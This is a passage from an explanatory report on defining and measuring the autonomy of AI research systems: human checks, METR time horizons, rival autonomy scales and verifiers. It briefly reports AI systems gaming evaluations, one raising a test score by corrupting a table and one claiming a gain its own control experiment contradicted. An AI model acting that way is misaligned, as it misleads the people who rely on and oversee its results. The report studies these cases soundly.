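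A laboratory can test how well its human reviewers catch flawed proposals from an AI system. Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the system's real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. US authorities already test airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray feeds. Such tests may overstate how well reviewers normally perform, because reviewers can become more careful if they suspect a test.

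If a supervisor reads a system's work and could stop it at any time but never needs to, the supervisor's presence does not keep the system at L2, because L2 requires that the work depend on the checking. Ding and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 systems they examined had at least one point where a person could enter the process, but that figure doesn't show how often a person had to intervene.

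Two years without an intervention are strong evidence if the supervisor examined the work and the projects were hard, but weak evidence if nobody checked the work or every project resembled the last. If the system also dealt with lost data, broken equipment and contradictory results during those two years, its record would begin to support L4.

A system might work unattended for a month and produce 100 results, 80 of them wrong. It passes the control test because it made every branch decision. It fails the credibility test because a reader cannot rely on any result until somebody has sorted the 20 correct ones from the rest. Finding those 20 may be worth the effort, but whoever does the sorting is doing an essential part of the research that the system left undone.

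### Objections to the definition

The survey does not define "routine", so it is unclear whether checking one branch in ten would qualify, or one in a hundred. How much the results would suffer if the checks stopped is a better measure than the number of checks, because a monthly check may improve the results more than a daily one.

An institute could test whether its human checks verify results by running some projects with the checks and similar ones without them. Independent experts would then examine all the results, code and logs without knowing which projects had been checked. If the two groups were equally sound, the checks were not working as verification. Liu and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, although their human participants helped with the research as well as checking it.

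People would still have to decide how large a loss of quality is acceptable, and the answer should be stricter for a drug trial than for a wheat forecast. The answer may also differ between parts of one project. *ZGCM-1* describes work in which AI ran experiments with high autonomy but needed much closer human direction to design model architectures. A claim to have reached AutoResearch L3 therefore means little without the type of research and the error rate.

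Another objection is that people check human scientists' work too. Supervisors read students' drafts, and peer reviewers judge papers before journals publish them. If outside checking means that AI isn't leading the research, then perhaps no human scientist leads research either.

Under this definition, some human researchers don't lead their projects either. A new student whose supervisor must check each analysis before the next one begins is not leading the project. An experienced scientist usually does lead, because the ordinary work can proceed without those checks. Peer reviewers generally see the work after the scientist has chosen which branches to pursue, rejected the failures and decided that the result is worth submitting. The survey allows similar outside scrutiny of AI, even at L4.

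Experienced scientists make mistakes that their colleagues find later, so an occasional error that reaches a reviewer cannot disqualify an AI system. The system should be compared with a competent human team in the same field, based on everything each would have submitted without outside help.

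## Why pipeline length does not measure autonomy

*AutoResearch AI* holds that the boundary between AutoResearch L2 and AutoResearch L3 is "not determined by pipeline length alone", even though a system that gets further without help seems more autonomous. Developers often advertise how many stages their pipelines cover or how long their agents can run. An L3 system does have to coordinate a large part of a project, but a pipeline that already does so gets no closer to L3 by becoming longer.

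### Three meanings of length

People use "length" for the number of stages in a pipeline, for the time it runs unattended, and for the time a person would need to do the same work. These can vary independently.

A pipeline's stage count depends on how its developers divide up the software. AutoResearchClaw has 23 stages and the pipeline in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* has six agents, but both go from an idea to a paper. A developer could split each of the 23 stages in two, making 46, without changing what the system does.

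*Running time* depends on the model's speed and on how many agents work at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an engineer who asked the company's model, Claude, to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude isolated the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally take two to three days. A slower model that took two days to do the same work would have been no more autonomous.

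In another Anthropic project, Claude agents spent 800 hours studying whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. That could be one agent working around the clock for a month or 100 agents working for eight hours each. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but nobody could infer this division of work from the total hours.

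*Human time* is how long a skilled person would take to do the task. It indicates difficulty better than running time does, and the best-known measure of AI progress is based on it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the human time of the tasks that it completes successfully half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

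1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. If there are no reliable times for a task, METR relies on an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, with six runs at each, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results. The logarithm of its odds of success is *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*), where *t* is the human time and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data.
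4. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*. The 80% horizon is shorter, because a model succeeds more reliably at shorter tasks.

The horizon is not the time an agent can work alone, though it is often mistaken for that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this correction and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the calculation ignores the AI's running time.

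A long task must also be a single coherent piece of work. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same reasoning, a pipeline that writes 100 papers, each of which would take a person a week, has done a week-long task 100 times.

Time horizons have grown quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 12-hour figure a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take to do them. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, raising the number estimated to take at least eight hours from 14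 to 31, but in May it still warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

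The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doublings also do not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian studied 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

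None of these figures measures how much human checking a project needs. A model with a one-week horizon fails at about half of week-long tasks. In METR's tests, a program identifies the failures, and people then review suspicious runs in case the model cheated. A research project usually has no such program, so someone still has to find out which parts of the work succeeded.

### The argument against length

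Developers can add stages to a pipeline without moving any judgment from people to AI. Suppose a pipeline runs experiments and drafts a paper, and a researcher checks both. Its developers then add three stages that format the references, draw a graphical summary and prepare slides. The pipeline is longer, but the researcher has the same checking to do.

According to *AutoResearch AI*, literature search, drafting and coding have been comparatively easy to automate, while validation, rejection and exception handling have remained difficult. The stages that developers can most easily add to a pipeline therefore tend to replace the least human judgment.

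A long pipeline can need more human checking than a short one. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A timer and a fixed set of correctness tests show whether each version is an improvement, so the loop doesn't need a person between rounds. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is still far too narrow to count as AI-led research. The AI Scientist covers a whole research project, but people had to check its ideas, code and papers.

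A laboratory that hears a system is "AI-led" should be able to conclude that people no longer have to check its ordinary work. Whether they do affects how many people the laboratory must employ and how fast it can work. Suppose it has five reviewers who each work 40 hours a week, and each project takes two hours to review. The laboratory can release 100 reviewed projects a week, whether its pipelines produce 100 or 10,000. Anthropic expects a similar bottleneck in its own work if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

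Neither running time nor human time can establish who is leading the research, though both can be useful for other purposes. Running time matters to somebody buying computing power, and human time helps to estimate how much labour a system saves.

This argument rules out length as the boundary, but it does not prove that routine verification should replace it. Someone could accept that length is irrelevant and still think AI leads only when it chooses the research question.

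### Two invented projects

Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system why some patients return within a month of going home. The project has 40 consequential transitions, such as deciding which records to use, how to treat missing data and when to drop an explanation. The AI does all the work over three weeks, but at every transition a statistician reads the output and either approves it or sends it back. When the group skipped these checks in earlier projects, the conclusions were often wrong.

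A software company asks another AI system why its search engine is slow on certain queries. The project has six transitions, from choosing the first explanation to test to reporting the cause. The AI finishes in two hours, and nobody checks any of the transitions. Outside engineers have examined the company's last 200 projects of this kind and found the conclusions as reliable as those of the company's own engineers.

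The hospital project has more stages, runs longer and would take a person more time, but it is still human-verified pipeline automation, or L2-P. The software project is the better candidate for AutoResearch L3, provided the engineers did not give the AI a list of causes to work through. If the hospital dismissed its statistician, its pipeline would run for three weeks without interruption, but it would still be at AutoResearch L2 because the results would still need checking.

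### How errors accumulate

Some simple arithmetic shows why long projects need good checks. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that any uncaught error spoils the result, and that the project repairs every error it catches. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *c* the share of errors that a check catches. An error then gets through a given step with probability *e*(1 − *c*), and the chance that a project of *n* steps ends with a sound result is:

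(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The table uses an error rate of 3% per step.

| Quality of the check | 6 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 83% | 54% | 30% |
| Catches half of errors | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 98% | 94% | 89% |

Suppose the hospital's statistician catches 90% of errors and each transition counts as one step. The hospital project, which is less autonomous, then has an 89% chance of a sound result, compared with 83% for the unchecked software project.

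Suppose the hospital replaces the statistician with a program that catches the same 90% of errors. The chance of success remains 89%, but the project no longer depends on a person to check it. If the hospital instead keeps the statistician, but overwork causes them to miss half the errors, the chance falls to 55% and the project still depends on a person. The quality of the check affects the project's reliability but not its autonomy, which depends on who must do the checking.

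A better AI can have the same effect as a better check. If the error rate per step fell from 3% to 0.3%, an unchecked project of 40 steps would succeed 89% of the time. An unchecked project would become more likely to fail than succeed at about 230 steps, rather than at 23.

Real errors cluster in particular tasks, so they are not independent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

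When errors cluster in some projects, more projects succeed overall at the same average error rate. Suppose the AI never errs in half of its projects and errs at 6% of steps in the other half. The average error rate is still 3%, but 65% of unchecked 20-step projects succeed, compared with 54% when errors are spread evenly. The harder projects, however, succeed only 29% of the time. Clustering can also weaken checks, because a reviewer who shares the AI's misconception may miss the same mistake at every step.

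The assumption that any uncaught error is fatal is also too harsh. The AI Scientist named the wrong graphics chips, but that error did not affect its main numbers, whereas test examples in the training data can undermine a whole paper. The percentages in the table are therefore illustrations, and a laboratory would need its own error rates to make a forecast.

### The precedent of driving automation

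SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into Levels 0 to 5, which do not depend on the length of the trip. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the car when necessary. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching while the system operates under the conditions it was designed for, and need only be ready to take over when the car alerts them.

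A car could cross a continent at SAE Level 2, while another operates at Level 3 for only two miles of slow motorway traffic. The longer journey does not raise the first car's level, because its driver is responsible for watching the road and noticing mistakes the whole way.

Monitoring the road is like routine human verification, and taking over on request is like handling exceptions. SAE driving automation levels also apply to a particular feature under particular conditions, so a car may be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 2 on an open road. Similarly, an AI system could lead research on software performance while people still had to verify its work on hospital records.

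The comparison has limits. A driver can see within a second or two that a car is drifting out of its lane, but a researcher may discover a contaminated test set months after the paper appears. The scales also differ in that an SAE level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, while AutoResearch L3 requires credible results.

### Objections

Length does help predict where unchecked work will break down. In the table, an unchecked project succeeds 83% of the time at six steps and 30% at 40, so anyone deciding whether to leave a system alone would want to know the project's length. This is a good reason to state a length along with the level. For instance, a developer might claim that a system leads research on software performance in projects of up to 20 transitions. The 20 would limit the scope of the claim but would not be evidence for it.

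A limit taken from a benchmark could also be much too generous. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal gives the resulting horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam inferred those estimates from a separate index of AI capability, so the ratios are rough, but even a much smaller gap would matter to someone deciding when to stop checking.

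Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall. Six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

A more practical objection is that length is easier to measure than dependence on people. METR can time professionals and score AI agents automatically. Comparing projects with and without human checks takes much more work.

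Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses the word "streetlighting" for extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. It points out that fine-tuning a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. METR's latest tests support this concern. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

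Deciding which evaluation is worth running is close to branch selection, so this weakness bears directly on whether AI can lead research. The weakness may not last, since Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

Length is also losing some of its practical advantage, since most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates. Researchers have begun to measure branch decisions directly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November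 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These results track improvement at deciding what to try next, whatever the length of the project. They don't show that the models have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly.

The most difficult objection is that a verification test may measure human trust more than it measures the system. Suppose two laboratories use identical software for identical projects, but one director insists on checking everything and the other laboratory checks nothing. Under the test, only the second laboratory's research would count as AI-led, which would be odd because both use the same software.

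The test avoids this result if it depends on whether the work would suffer without the checks, because the answer is then the same for both laboratories. Trust still has some influence, because people decide how much evidence is enough.

The cautious laboratory can collect that evidence while keeping its checks by recording every error its reviewers correct. Suppose the reviewers examine 1,000 transitions and find three errors, and in a separate test they catch about 90% of planted flaws. The true error rate is then roughly 0.33%. Under the same assumptions as before, an unchecked 20-step project would succeed about 94% of the time. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, but with a longer record the director could decide whether the checks were still necessary.

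## Other scales of research autonomy

Several groups have published scales of research autonomy, and the same system can rank very differently on them. *AutoResearch AI* places The AI Scientist at AutoResearch L2. Three months later, Ding and colleagues placed it at L4, the highest level at which they found any system. The disagreement is mostly about what the level should record, rather than how much the system can do.

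### How The AI Scientist can be at both L2 and L4

Ding and colleagues define six levels:

- **L0:** AI assists a researcher.
- **L1:** A model can search and write code, but a person drives the work.
- **L2:** The system completes one bounded stage of research by itself.
- **L3:** It chains several stages together, from idea to report.
- **L4:** It feeds its results back, so that they shape its next step.
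- **L5:** It carries out open-ended research, which Ding and colleagues treat as an aspiration.

The first version of The AI Scientist reaches L4 because it uses the numbers from one experiment to plan the next. AI Scientist-v2 reaches it through its tree search. Both systems use an internal score to decide what to do next, with no outside check.

In the first version, this loop also runs only within a single paper, because finished papers did not affect what the system studied next.

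A system can reach L4 on this scale even if people approve its work at every step. Ding and colleagues rate nine systems at L4, and they list per-step approval as one of the forms of human involvement in three of them. If the work depended on those approvals, all three would stay at AutoResearch L2 under the AutoResearch rule.

The two surveys largely agree about The AI Scientist itself, describing a system that takes a topic from people and produces a manuscript that somebody else still has to verify. Ding and colleagues conclude that such systems automate producing research artifacts but do not yet provide the independent verification needed to trust their claims. Tie and colleagues place the system at L2-P for nearly the same reason.

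The surveys differ in where they record verification. Ding and colleagues focus mainly on what a reviewer can inspect, so they use levels to sort systems and record released code, random seeds, novelty checks and human involvement separately. Their level alone therefore doesn't indicate whether a system's results are sound. Tie and colleagues build verification into the AutoResearch level, but that level doesn't indicate whether a system adapts to its results, because a pipeline that never adapts can also be at L2-P.

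### Scales for other purposes

Ross King helped develop Adam, a robot that ran its own yeast experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King argues that researchers should describe progress with one autonomy scale instead of several overlapping ones. King's scale runs from Level 0, where AI is an ordinary computational tool, to Level 5, where AI identifies important problems and investigates them without human intervention. At Level 2, a system joins several tasks but needs substantial human selection or approval. At Level 3, it runs a closed loop to investigate a question that people set.

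King measures only how much people intervene, and wants researchers to report capability, reliability and scientific importance separately. On this scale, a Level 3 system might make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A system that worked alone for years and was usually wrong could be at King's Level 5 but could not reach L3 on the AutoResearch scale.

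The AI Scientist is hard to place on King's scale. A single unattended run resembles Level 4, at which a system generates hypotheses, tests them and communicates its conclusions within a broad domain. But in the workshop experiment, people selected among ideas, attempts and drafts. King recommends basing the level on the interventions people made, weighting each by its scientific significance, so replacing a bottle of reagent counts for much less than supplying the key idea. By that standard, the workshop paper belongs at Level 2.

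Zimmer and colleagues designed their scale to help researchers decide how to use AI for a particular task. At Level 0, the researcher uses no AI. At Level 1, AI is a consultant that answers questions, and at Level 2 it is a typist that writes code without running it. At Level 3, it is a collaborator that waits for each new task. At Level 4, the highest level, it is a research associate that continues without waiting for each new task.

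Even at Level 4, periodic human review is "an integral part" of the process, so the scale ends within AutoResearch L2. Zimmer and colleagues want the researcher to remain the principal investigator, and contrast their approach with The AI Scientist, which they say seems to remove people from research entirely. That description doesn't fit the workshop experiment, so the sources differ somewhat on the facts.

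*ZGCM-1* assesses how much of its team's work in building a language model could be taken over by AI agents. Nine core contributors rated 11 kinds of task from L1 to L5. The team then agreed on L4 for running experiments and for deployment, L2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms, and L3 for the other seven. At L5, unlike L4, AI forms the research objectives. The team included L5 as a reference point for full autonomy but assigned it to no task.

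Choosing a question well and answering it soundly are separate abilities, so a laboratory that knows only that an AI set the objective cannot tell whether to trust the result. Fujimura's system chose its own questions, but in its last run it claimed a gain that its own control experiment contradicted. There is still a reasonable case for using objectives as the main boundary, because someone who only answers other people's questions has a limited claim to be leading research, however good the answers are.

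*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design decision that need not depend on the agent's capabilities, so developers could run the same agent at a low level or a high one. This makes sense for a scale that describes how people have set up an agent, but a laboratory could not use it to determine whether its checks were necessary.

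The rule closest to AutoResearch's comes from chemistry. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) sets an agent's level by the largest feedback loop it can reliably close "without mandatory human intervention". The loop covers computation at L2, physical experiments at L3 and the research agenda at L4. A system that works entirely on a computer, as The AI Scientist does, could not rise above L2 on this scale even if its results never needed checking. Its L2 rating here would be unrelated to its L2 rating in the AutoResearch survey.

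### Comparing the levels

Matching levels by number across two scales can be misleading, even when their definitions use similar words. People handle exceptions at L2 on the *ZGCM-1* scale, where AI follows procedures they have specified, but at L3 in the AutoResearch survey, where they have stopped checking ordinary steps. At *ZGCM-1* L3, people must still approve consequential decisions, which would normally mean AutoResearch L2. Work at *ZGCM-1* L4 might pass the control test for AutoResearch L3, but the *ZGCM-1* team says its levels do not describe output quality, so it would still be unclear whether the work passes the credibility test.

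The table compares The AI Scientist with EvoScientist, a 2026 pipeline. Ding and colleagues credit EvoScientist with all ten research stages they track, from forming ideas to reviewing the paper. "Inferred" marks a placement that follows from a scale's definitions but that the scale's developers did not make.

| Scale | What raises the level | The AI Scientist | EvoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoResearch AI* | Ordinary progress stops depending on routine human checks | L2-P | L2-P |
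| Ding and colleagues | The system joins more stages, then feeds its results back | L4 | L3 |
| King | People intervene less | Level 2 for the workshop paper (inferred) | Level 2 to 4, depending on how much people select (inferred) |
| *ZGCM-1* | AI takes over procedures, then decisions, then objectives | L4 for running experiments (inferred) | L4 for running experiments (inferred) |
| Zimmer and colleagues | AI does more between one human instruction and the next | Level 4 (inferred) | Level 4 (inferred) |

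EvoScientist's L3 rating is slightly puzzling because Ding and colleagues list closed-loop iteration among its stages, which suggests L4 by their definition. Deciding whether a loop counts evidently takes some judgment, and another rater might have decided differently.

### Whether two raters would agree

Ding and colleagues tested this on a small scale. One person rated every system from the full text of its paper. A second, who did not see those ratings, rated a random sample of ten systems from their abstracts. The two agreed on the autonomy level for 50% of the sampled systems. They agreed 60% of the time on how a system checked its ideas for novelty and 90% of the time on which materials its developers had released.

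The 50% figure is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the ratings fall at three levels. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, five are at L2, ten at L3 and nine at L4. Two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree about 36% of the time.

On the other hand, ten systems is a small sample. With five agreements out of ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81%. The second rater also had much less information than the first, since an abstract may not mention that people chose the topic or approved each step. But missing information may not fully explain the disagreement, because abstracts rarely mention released code and prompts either, and agreement on those was high.

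The test therefore gives a reason to distrust small differences between levels, which Ding and colleagues call "coarse labels". It does not show that half of their ratings are wrong, because the second rater was not checking the first rater's reading of the papers. It also does not measure how consistently people would apply the AutoResearch levels, which neither rater used.

The percentage of exact agreement also does not show how far apart the raters were when they disagreed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers rated how much 20 people had delegated to AI, on a five-level scale. They too agreed exactly only 50% of the time, but their ratings were never more than one level apart. Their weighted kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than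 small ones.

The nine *ZGCM-1* contributors had all worked on the project they were rating, so they knew far more about it than someone reading an abstract. Even so, their published ratings imply that two contributors picked at random would give a task the same level only about 53% of the time, and would be within one level of each other 88% of the time. For model evaluation, seven contributors chose L4, one chose L3 and one chose L1. They may have had different parts of the work in mind, since a task such as evaluation includes both running a standard test and deciding what to test.

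Raters can agree much more closely when the evidence is explicit. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), two researchers used a five-level scale to classify what software developers wrote about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, and reached a kappa of 0.94. The developers had stated their preferences, whereas someone rating a research system has to work out from a paper who made which decisions. King's proposal to keep a full record of human interventions would supply some of the missing evidence.

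### One label or several ratings

King recommends a single scale for autonomy but opposes giving a whole system a single score, which could hide that the system is highly autonomous but scientifically weak, or capable but unsafe. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI agents in general, with a profile that rates autonomy, effectiveness, goal complexity and range of abilities separately.

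Autonomy can also be divided into separate aspects. Ding and colleagues base their levels on five aspects of a system, and the history of the first AI Scientist suggests what a profile across such aspects might look like.

| Aspect | What it covers | The AI Scientist in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Who selects the problem or the next action | People chose the subfield and supplied working code; the system chose among its own ideas and planned the experiments |
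| Judgment | Who decides whether the work is new, valid and sufficient | The system scored its own papers, but people had to find the serious errors |
| Execution | Whether the system runs experiments without approval at each step | It did |
| Iteration | Whether results change what the system does | They changed later experiments on the same idea, but not later ideas |
| Accountability | Whether others can inspect the process | The team released code, prompts, random seeds and logs |

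The table shows why the system has two different levels. It reaches L4 on Ding and colleagues' scale because of the iteration row, but stays at AutoResearch L2 because of the judgment row. Two people could agree on every row and still disagree about which level is right.

Averaging can hide just as much. The 11 levels that the *ZGCM-1* team agreed on average exactly 3, but a manager who read "L3" would not learn that agents could run experiments almost independently or that people still had to direct the model's design.

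Narrower ratings may also be more repeatable. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, two researchers agreed on half of their overall delegation ratings, which used a five-level scale, but on 91% of their classifications of how each person handled four phases of the work. The phase classifications used different categories, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

Raters are less likely to agree on a whole profile than on a single rating, however. If they agreed 80% of the time on each of five aspects, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce identical profiles only 33% of the time, though they would at least know which aspects they disagreed about. The greater problem is that a laboratory deciding whether it can stop checking an AI system's work needs a yes or no, and with five ratings it still has to work out which of them matter.

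For that decision, the AutoResearch label is more useful than a level based on feedback loops because it combines control of the branches with evidence that the results are sound. "AutoResearch L2-P" means that people still had to verify the work. The label is easier to check if it is published with the observations behind it, such as that people chose three ideas, compared the manuscripts and found duplicated test data.

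## When a proof, a test or a measurement replaces the human check

A laboratory can stop checking an AI system's work if something else reliably catches the mistakes. A *verifier* is whatever accepts or rejects a result, such as a person, a proof checker, a test, a physical measurement or another model. Verifiers differ in how easily a wrong result gets past them and in which kinds of mistake they can detect.

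### What each verifier can certify

Ding and colleagues rank verifiers by whether a result that passes must be true and by how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. Their ranking has eight tiers, and most of the research agents they surveyed rely on the weaker ones. The table shows the five main kinds of verifier in the order Ding and colleagues rank them.

| Verifier, strongest first | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
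|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result is new |
| Executable test | The code gave acceptable output on the inputs tested | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Physical measurement | This sample had this property under these conditions | Why it did, and whether other samples would |
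| Human judgment | An expert found the work convincing | Whatever the expert missed |
| Model judging a model | The work looks good to the model | Whether the claim is true |

A proof checker such as Lean works on mathematics written in a formal language. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier ones, and persuasive writing can't make it accept a false step. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture, so if somebody translates the conjecture wrongly, it will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

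Tests are easier to pass for the wrong reason. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which AI systems had to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster by reusing text it had already read. One system wrote code that raised the score by moving values between columns within each row, which corrupted the table.

Physical measurements are hard to fake, because a film either conducts electricity or it doesn't. But if a robot measures 500 films, the results only cover films of the kind it made. The robot could also misidentify a material if its instruments can't detect what distinguishes that material from a similar one.

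People can ask questions that no automatic check covers, such as whether a comparison is fair or a problem is worth solving, but they also disagree about whether a proof is acceptable. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that five mathematicians graded the same AI-written proof. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because it dismissed an important step as standard. They still disagreed after discussing it.

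Models are the weakest verifiers, but they have some use. A model can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but it needs data, code or a formal proof to establish whether an experiment ran correctly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system Liu helped develop, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tries to confirm them. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. It also found an error in a number-theory paper in which three leading AI systems had found none after 12 rounds of review. A person can confirm a mistake that a model points out, but a model's failure to find mistakes is weak evidence that the work is sound.

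This ranking orders verifiers by how hard they are to fool, not by how many kinds of mistake they catch. For example, AI Scientist-v2's automatic checks missed duplicated test data in its arithmetic project, but people found it. A laboratory that replaces an expert with a higher-ranked verifier could therefore get less reliable results if the expert also checked things that the verifier doesn't.

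The ranking also applies to individual claims rather than whole systems. Ding and colleagues cite AI agents that run telescopes. Follow-up observations can show whether an agent chose the right object to look at, but nothing checks its explanation of what it saw. They warn that readers may trust the unchecked claim because it appears beside a well-checked one.

### Verifier-matched autonomy

*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, a survey at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces the principle of *verifier-matched autonomy*. According to this principle, a system's apparent autonomy means something only relative to the strength, cost and delay of the verifier available for its claims. In an earlier version of the survey, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds of research:

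- **Formal mathematics:** Once somebody has formalised the problem, AI can search for proofs and repair them with a great deal of autonomy, because the checker is part of the loop.
- **Research on code and data:** AI can rerun an analysis and compare the results. People still help to frame the question, judge novelty and interpret errors.
- **Physical sciences:** Simulators and instruments give useful feedback, but success with them is only a proxy for the final scientific claim.
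- **Biology and medicine:** The decisive tests are slow, expensive and outside the system. AI can rank hypotheses, design experiments and analyse existing data, but it should not write as if the tests had already happened.

Mathematical results can take very little work to verify. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has an inverse. The counterexample is a single explicit formula in three variables. According to Liu, others verified it with a proof checker within a day.

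A strong verifier provides little assurance if it is too slow or expensive to use on most of the work. Suppose an AI proposes 100 battery materials a week, and a laboratory can test ten a month. Even if the laboratory's measurements are excellent, they cover only about 2% of the proposals, so the AI must either wait for results or build on untested ideas.

The survey calls it a *closure failure* when work appears settled before anyone has adequately verified its claims. A polished paper about 20 untested battery materials would be an example. Beneventano and colleagues think this danger grows when developers increase a system's autonomy without improving its verifier.

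Verifier-matched autonomy helps explain why the same software might reach AutoResearch L3 in one field and stay at L2 in another. But it can't replace the AutoResearch rule, because the best available verifier may be a team of experts, and a system matched to that team could still depend on people to check everything it does.

### Mechanical and validated loops

In a closed loop, results shape the next step. Ding and colleagues call the loop *mechanical* if an internal score drives it and *validated* if an outside check, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, decides whether a result changes the next hypothesis.

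Seven of the nine systems classed as closed-loop have mechanical loops, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Claw AI Lab's developers claimed a closed loop, but the material they released does not show how the feedback works. Only CAMEO has a validated loop.

CAMEO, a materials research platform from 2020, predates agents based on language models. An algorithm picks an experiment, an instrument measures a real sample, and the measurement determines which experiment comes next. If the algorithm is wrong about a material, the next measurement can correct it.

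Two newer systems come close. MASTER also searches for materials, but it uses a computed score of its success at the task to guide its search, and a human expert reads the results after the run. Physical experiments never influence its next hypothesis. With ChatBattery, chemists make the recommended material in a laboratory. This is an outside check, but it comes at the end and confirms only the final candidate, so it would not reveal whether ChatBattery had dropped a better material earlier.

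Having an outside check and working independently of people are separate achievements. CAMEO has a validated loop, but Ding and colleagues record that people set its topic and had input at every step. If sound progress depended on that input, CAMEO would belong at AutoResearch L2. The AI Scientist can run for hours without human approval, but it has no outside check on its conclusions.

A system classed as "mechanical" can still be reliable. One of the seven mechanical systems, SR-Scientist, looks for equations that fit data, and these can be tested by how well they predict new data. Ding and colleagues themselves rank executable tests second only to formal proof. An internal score is a good guide when it measures what people want, such as how fast a program runs, but a poor one when it is a substitute for that, such as an AI reviewer's opinion used in place of scientific merit.

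Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they audited 21 systems for *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*. They argue that self-evaluation has replaced independent validation, and that developers could correct this without making their systems less autonomous in running experiments.

### What an auditor needs to see

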